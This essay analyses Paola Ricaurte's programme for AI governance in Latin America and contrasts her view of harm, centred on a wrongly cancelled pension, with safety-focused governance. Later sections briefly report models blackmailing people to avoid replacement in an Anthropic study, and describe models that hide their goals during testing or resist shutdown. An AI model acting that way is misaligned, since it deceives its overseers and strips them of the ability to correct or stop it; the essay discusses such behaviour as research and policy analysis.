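- Rules for the whole life cycle would start before anyone trained the model, with a public statement of its purpose and the data behind it, and would continue until the agency had deleted the data and disposed of the machines.
- Supply-chain disclosure would tell the public who financed the system, who made the processors and who wrote and labelled what went into the model.
- Permanent audits would follow the model as it changed. Fraudsters adapt and the agency retrains, so an inspection in January may say little about the version in use by June.
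- Redress would give the bakery's owner the reasons for the decision, a human review and compensation for a mistake.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the closest thing to Ricaurte's programme in a large Latin American country. Under the version that the Senate passed in December 2024, people affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Developers and users would have to assess the systems' impact, and regulators could fine a company up to 50 million reais or 2% of its turnover for a violation. The bill is weaker on supply chains than Ricaurte's programme, and it follows the European method of sorting systems by risk. Senators also removed social network algorithms from the high-risk list before the vote. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took up the bill in 2025, but the full chamber did not vote on it that year. Peru moved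 faster, with a law in 2023 and detailed regulations in 2025, so binding rules are possible in the region.

Strict rules could slow local firms more than foreign ones. Google can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of users, while a ten-person start-up in Guadalajara cannot. Many small firms also build on American models and could not disclose a supply chain that their supplier keeps secret. Punishing them for that would deepen the dependence Ricaurte wants to end. A better law would put the duty to disclose on the supplier and reserve permanent audits for systems that can do serious damage. This would weaken her rule a little, since small firms can also produce harmful systems, but a uniform rule would probably protect the largest companies from competition.

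Mexico is also bound by its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, in force since 2020, which bars it from requiring companies to keep their computing facilities in the country as a condition of doing business. The agreement restricts demands for source code and the algorithms in it, although regulators may ask for them in a specific investigation. A permanent audit of a private American system might not fit that exception. However, the agreement's digital chapter does not cover government procurement, so Mexico could start by writing Ricaurte's conditions into government contracts.

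### A common Latin American position

These constraints are a large part of Ricaurte's case for a joint regional strategy. A government that demands disclosure from Amazon on its own risks losing the investment to a neighbour. Amazon would find it harder to play governments off against each other if they made the same demand as a bloc.

Latin America has begun to develop regional AI governance. The Santiago Declaration of 2023 adopted UNESCO's principles and set up a working group to prepare a regional council on AI. Like Ricaurte's work, it emphasizes human rights and regional cooperation, but it does not establish audits, a duty to disclose or a right to redress. Mexico's science minister again called for cooperation among Latin American and Caribbean countries at a United Nations meeting in July 2026, according to *México llama a fortalecer la cooperación regional para el desarrollo ético*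 (Vazquez, 2026).

A binding regional agreement looks unlikely, and Ricaurte largely concedes this. She told the Institute of Network Cultures that an articulated regional vision is difficult given the advance of the right and of authoritarian governments. Economic interests also divide the region. She says Mexico has no policy against extractive industries and accepts any investment that promises growth, and its neighbours want data centres too. Mexico sends most of its server exports to the United States, so it has more to lose from an American trade reprisal than, say, Uruguay. Smaller steps would need less agreement. Two or three regulators could share auditors or use the same disclosure form, and others could join later.

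### Seven grants for 129 proposals

While she waits for governments to act, Ricaurte funds alternatives through the feminist AI network she coordinates. Its October 2025 call drew 129 proposals from across Latin America, but it could fund only seven. Applicants included Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, young people from the outskirts of Brazilian cities and collectives of trans sex workers. She said she could fund more of them with three times the money.

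The figures are good evidence that many groups want to build their own tools and lack the money. They don't show that the tools would work or last, and a low success rate is normal for grant schemes. The network's $500,000 in grants is also tiny next to the state's projects, with Coatlicue's budget roughly 650 times as large. Ricaurte acknowledges that the network works on software and applications and cannot yet take on computing capacity or cables, so a community may govern its own tool and still run it on a rented American server.

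Ricaurte says she relies on foreign funding, in this case from Canada, because Mexico has no funds for this work. She would like a public policy of community innovation to replace that foreign funding. Mexican public money would carry its own risk, because some of the groups she wants to support are in conflict with the state.

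## What counts as AI risk: her view and safety-focused governance

Ricaurte funds community-built tools because she thinks the dominant kind of AI causes harm even when it works as its makers intended. If she is right, testing AI systems for faults will miss much of the harm.

Most research on AI harm looks at bias, for example in face-recognition software that fails more often on dark-skinned women. In her 2025 article, Ricaurte Quijano calls this approach narrow and warns that by looking only at the tree we may lose sight of the forest. *Understanding AI and power* similarly contrasts the usual view in the Global North, that harm is a technical failure better metrics can fix, with the view that harm is a symptom of how unevenly power, labour and data are distributed.

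Ricaurte defines violence as the capacity to produce harm that comes from unequal power, and harm as the effect on particular people and places. By this definition, a government can do violence to a man by stopping his pension. Readers who take violence to mean only physical force will find some of her sentences much stronger than her evidence, such as the one that calls AI "a technology for extermination". That sentence refers only to AI that the powerful create, govern and use.

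### Walter Ferguson's pension

Ricaurte's main case is Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from Cahuita, a fishing village on the coast of Costa Rica, who died in 2023 at 103. In his song "Computer", he describes how the government gave him a pension and then took it away because officials believed, based on a computer, that he had "a lot of money and property". In Ricaurte's reading, Ferguson understood quite well what had gone wrong but still could not reverse it.

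The three processes from *Ethics for the majority world* help to explain how this could happen, though she does not take Ferguson's case through them herself:

- *Datafication*: before a computer could judge his wealth, somebody had to reduce his life to records. A register might list a house and a plot of land without showing that they earned him nothing.
- *Algorithmisation*: a rule compared those records with the limit for receiving a pension and put him on the wrong side of it.
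- *Automation*: the officials treated the output as a decision and stopped the payments.

Many AI policies rely on a human to review what the machine recommends. In the song, Ferguson had more than one such reviewer, but "the officials they all agree". Perhaps they trusted the computer more than they trusted him, or disagreeing with it would have meant extra work. Ricaurte told Aguiar that governments which delegate authority to algorithms also detach themselves from the consequences.

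Ricaurte wants to follow harm across three scales. The micro scale covers individuals and communities. At this scale, she says, Ferguson suffered economic harm, social harm because he could no longer improve his living conditions, and "epistemic" harm because an opaque system and institutional barriers kept him from reclaiming his rights. The meso scale covers countries and institutions, in this case the Costa Rican state. Here she points out that American companies own most digital infrastructure, hardware and software, which she thinks puts the sovereignty of majority-world states in question. The macro scale covers the world order, and she places American dominance of AI and its governance there.

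The case is strongest at the micro scale. Ricaurte relies on the words of the song and gives no date, agency or system. An official file might show that Ferguson appealed and lost, that he never appealed, or that he owned valuable land. The events in the song also could have happened without AI in the modern sense, since a clerk with a property register could have produced the same result. Ricaurte offers no evidence that a foreign company supplied the computer. She calls it crucial that Ferguson was the Black son of immigrants in a small coastal town. That may well explain why nobody listened to him, but to show it she would need to compare wrongful cancellations in Cahuita with those in, say, the capital.

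### Is the harm built in?

Ricaurte concludes that the harm from hegemonic AI is inherent rather than incidental, because the values in it "align with preserving the existing social order". A harm is incidental if a developer could remove it without changing the system's purpose or ownership. By that standard, Ferguson's loss looks incidental, because correcting his record could have restored his pension. Ricaurte could reply that the state would still use machines to check poor people, and that the next error would harm someone just as powerless.

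Systems that do harm with accurate data support her claim better. *Algorithmic emergence?*, an article on AI in healthcare that draws on her three processes, gives the example of the quality-adjusted life year, a unit for comparing medical treatments. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with a disability counts as less. If a year with a particular disability counts as 0.6, a drug that gives a disabled patient ten more years scores six, while a drug that gives a patient in full health ten more years scores ten. At the same price, a computer that ranks treatments by cost per unit will correctly rank the disabled patient's treatment lower. But health economists devised this measure to share out limited budgets, and it has this effect whether or not a technology company profits.

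Part of the claim is true by definition. If hegemonic AI is AI that serves the powerful, and violence is harm that comes from unequal power, then hardly any evidence could count against a link between them. The claim can be tested if it is read as a prediction that AI owned by large companies will leave people with little power worse off overall, and that fixing errors will not change this. Trials in which a company's product helped poor users for years, without doing greater harm to others, would count against it. So would evidence that public or community-owned systems do just as much harm, because then corporate ownership could not be the main cause.

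Ricaurte notes in her 2025 article that she used DeepL, a German company's translation software, to revise the English. She has complained that scholars who do not write in English are ignored in science, and a commercial AI product lowered that barrier for her. The benefit is small, and she could answer that in a fairer academic world she would not have needed to translate.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a more serious difficulty. From 2015 the government used automated income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Robodebt fits her view that automation lets officials disown their decisions. But it ran on simple arithmetic in a rich country, and the government set its purpose, so it is hard to blame on hegemonic AI.

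A fair test would compare particular systems. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* sets out questions about whose knowledge shapes a system, who benefits, and whom it neglects or makes vulnerable. An assessor could apply these to a commercial pension system and a public one, and count the wrongful cancellations in each.

### Whether community-built AI escapes

Ricaurte's support for community-built AI is consistent with her claim as long as "inherent" refers to hegemonic AI and not to the techniques. In a September 2024 El Cronista interview, *Experta de la Universidad de Harvard advierte sobre el colonialismo digital*, she said that AI is designed to accumulate capital but that people must reverse this logic. Her call to reverse it would make no sense if the logic were part of the mathematics. She wants smaller, local technologies that do not depend on endless growth.

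Her model for them is the "tequiology", an idea she takes from the Mixe linguist Yásnaya Aguilar. *Tequio* is the shared work that members of Indigenous communities in Mexico do towards a common goal. Ricaurte Quijano said in her 2023 talk that a tequiology would be a technology that everyone can take part in and that puts living with dignity before competition. She told Aguiar that this is not a utopia, since communities have long kept such practices going.

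She also cites Langdon Winner's thesis that artifacts have politics. Winner distinguished technologies that more or less require a certain political order, such as the atomic bomb with its strict chain of command, from technologies that people could have designed differently. Ricaurte's hopes depend on people being able to design AI differently.

The difficulty arises at her macro scale, because even a community tool needs chips made from mined minerals, and often a model that a company trained. If the whole life cycle counts, as she says it should, then the Yaqui people's water-monitoring tool also contributes to the extraction, though only a tiny amount compared with a commercial chatbot. It would be more accurate to say that harm comes in degrees and depends partly on a system's size and ownership.

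Her statements also conflict on how much freedom people have. In the 2025 article she refers to "the actual impossibility of rejecting this social order". A year earlier, in an interview with Carrijo and Escosteguy (2024), *Tecnologias digitais a partir de uma práxis política feminista*, she said that people contest algorithms all the time through their choice of software, refusal and art. The interview is more convincing, because Ferguson did contest the computer's decision in a song that people still listen to, even though he did not get his money back.

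### Extinction, superintelligence and a pause

Ricaurte does not appear to have taken a public position on human extinction from AI, on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or on a pause in AI development. The Berkman Klein Center quotes her 2024 remark to El País about who controls the debate and her July 2026 comments about data centres. Aguiar complains of "futuristic speculation" in the introduction to his interview with her, but the phrase is his.

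Ricaurte comes closest to discussing existential risk in her interview with TecScience, where she said one of her "existential worries" is the lack of serious discussion about lithium, water and "the sustainability of life in the near future". The threat she has in mind is ecological. Her distance from safety-focused governance has to be inferred from what she says about harm in general.

The risk of extinction from AI became a mainstream political subject in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts.

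Such warnings start from the concern that developers can't simply look up what goals a model has acquired, because they train it on huge amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. A model with the wrong goals might behave well during testing. As models work alone for longer, such a model could do more damage before anyone noticed, and a very capable one might prevent people from switching it off. That mistake may be impossible to correct, so on this view governments should act before they have proof.

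The main disagreement is that people who worry about extinction fear a model will escape its developers' control, whereas Ricaurte worries about models that their owners do control. If engineers made AI completely obedient and sold it to a defence ministry that spies on journalists, they would solve the first problem and make Ricaurte's worse. Many safety researchers would be alarmed too, since they also study misuse and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

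The two sides also differ over whose losses to examine. Arguments about extinction usually consider humanity as a whole, because everyone would die. Ricaurte asks who is harmed first, and in her talk she listed displaced communities, polluted land and water, and exploited workers. Her question matters even in a catastrophe, since an epidemic designed with AI would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce.

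The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is a good guide to what safety researchers count as risk. It groups the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the first edition, of January 2025, the systemic risks included the research gap between countries, market concentration and environmental damage, all close to Ricaurte's subjects. The second edition, of February 2026, has a narrower scope, and its section on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. A safety framework can therefore include her concerns, but they are among the easier ones to drop.

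Both sides have limited evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put sixteen models in charge of email at fictional companies, and many of the models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The researchers knew what each model had read and written, but the company and the victim were invented. Nobody knows what the computer did in the Ferguson case, which had a real victim. Neither case shows how often such things happen. Researchers could find out how common present harms are by going through agencies' files, but they can't measure the risk of extinction by counting past cases.

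### Remedies, and who would hold the power

Ricaurte and advocates of safety-focused governance agree more on remedies than on what the risks are. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so Ricaurte would probably like it least.

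An evaluator based inside the company resembles Ricaurte's permanent audit, and liability to third parties comes close to the reparation she demands. She told Aguiar that large corporations rarely take responsibility for the damage their systems cause, and the bills' sponsors don't seem willing to rely on self-regulation either. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Ricaurte has not asked for that, but she might support it because she dislikes endless growth.

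None of the three bills would have restored Ferguson's pension, because the program that misjudged him was almost certainly not a frontier model and the agency that used it was Costa Rican. Laws written for the most capable systems leave out the cheap, simple ones that many governments use to decide who gets a benefit.

Her own programme has the opposite gap. Auditors looking for discrimination will not notice that a model is hiding its aims unless they also know how to test for that. Community ownership does not stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model. Her rules for the whole life cycle of a system could in principle cover such models, but she has not said what inspectors should look for.

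The bills would also give the new powers to the US Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business and whose leadership people in countries such as Costa Rica have no vote on. In Ricaurte's view, this would leave the rules for AI with the country that already dominates the technology. A supporter of the bills could fairly answer that only the US government can send inspectors into American laboratories, and that waiting for a global body would leave those laboratories unsupervised for years. Other governments could still ask for the evaluation results and for their citizens' right to sue, which would meet part of her objection without delaying supervision.

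Ricaurte and AI safety advocates partly agree about military use. González quotes Ricaurte as saying that AI should be a public good and not "a geopolitical, military, or social control tool". The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015. Much safety testing, however, checks whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, while Ricaurte is at least as worried about what armies do under orders. She spoke to Aguiar of an "automated genocide" against the Palestinian people. At the Vatican conference she mentioned the deaths at a girls' school in Iran, though in González's account she does not explain what part AI played there. Legislators have done little to address either side's concerns about military AI, and the European Union's AI Act exempts all military systems.

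### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people like Ferguson. An essay in Noema, written after the 2023 statement, argues that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

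That is close to Ricaurte's view of where the danger lies, but she has not made the distraction argument herself. She instead criticizes research on bias for misplaced attention, since it deals with present harms but, in her opinion, misses the larger ones.

The distraction argument rests on the idea that people can worry about only so much. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the bigger concern.

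This is strong evidence about public opinion in two rich countries, but it does not show what happens to budgets and staff, where the critics have a better case. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 largely out of concern about frontier models. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus chose severe risks over the kind of harm Ricaurte studies, although national security and domestic politics probably had more to do with this than fear of extinction.

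Europe is a counterexample. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a major speech in September 2023. The European Union later adopted the AI Act, which classes systems that decide who can receive public benefits as high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, saying it wanted to make compliance easier for business. Commercial pressure, which Ricaurte has always blamed, threatened these protections more than talk of superintelligence did.

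Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI has also faded, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). People moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. If warnings about extinction had been holding back action on present harms, that action should have become somewhat easier as the warnings faded, but Mexico still has no AI law.

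Distraction is most likely in small governments, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A ministry with three people who understand machine learning can't have two of them attend a summit on frontier models and check its pension software in the same week. The conflict is less severe if the same people learn skills that serve both purposes. This fits the *Noema* essay's view that work on present concerns can also reduce the long-term danger. Ferguson needed an official who had learned to question a benefits system's output and had the authority to overrule it. Such an official would be useful in either kind of emergency.
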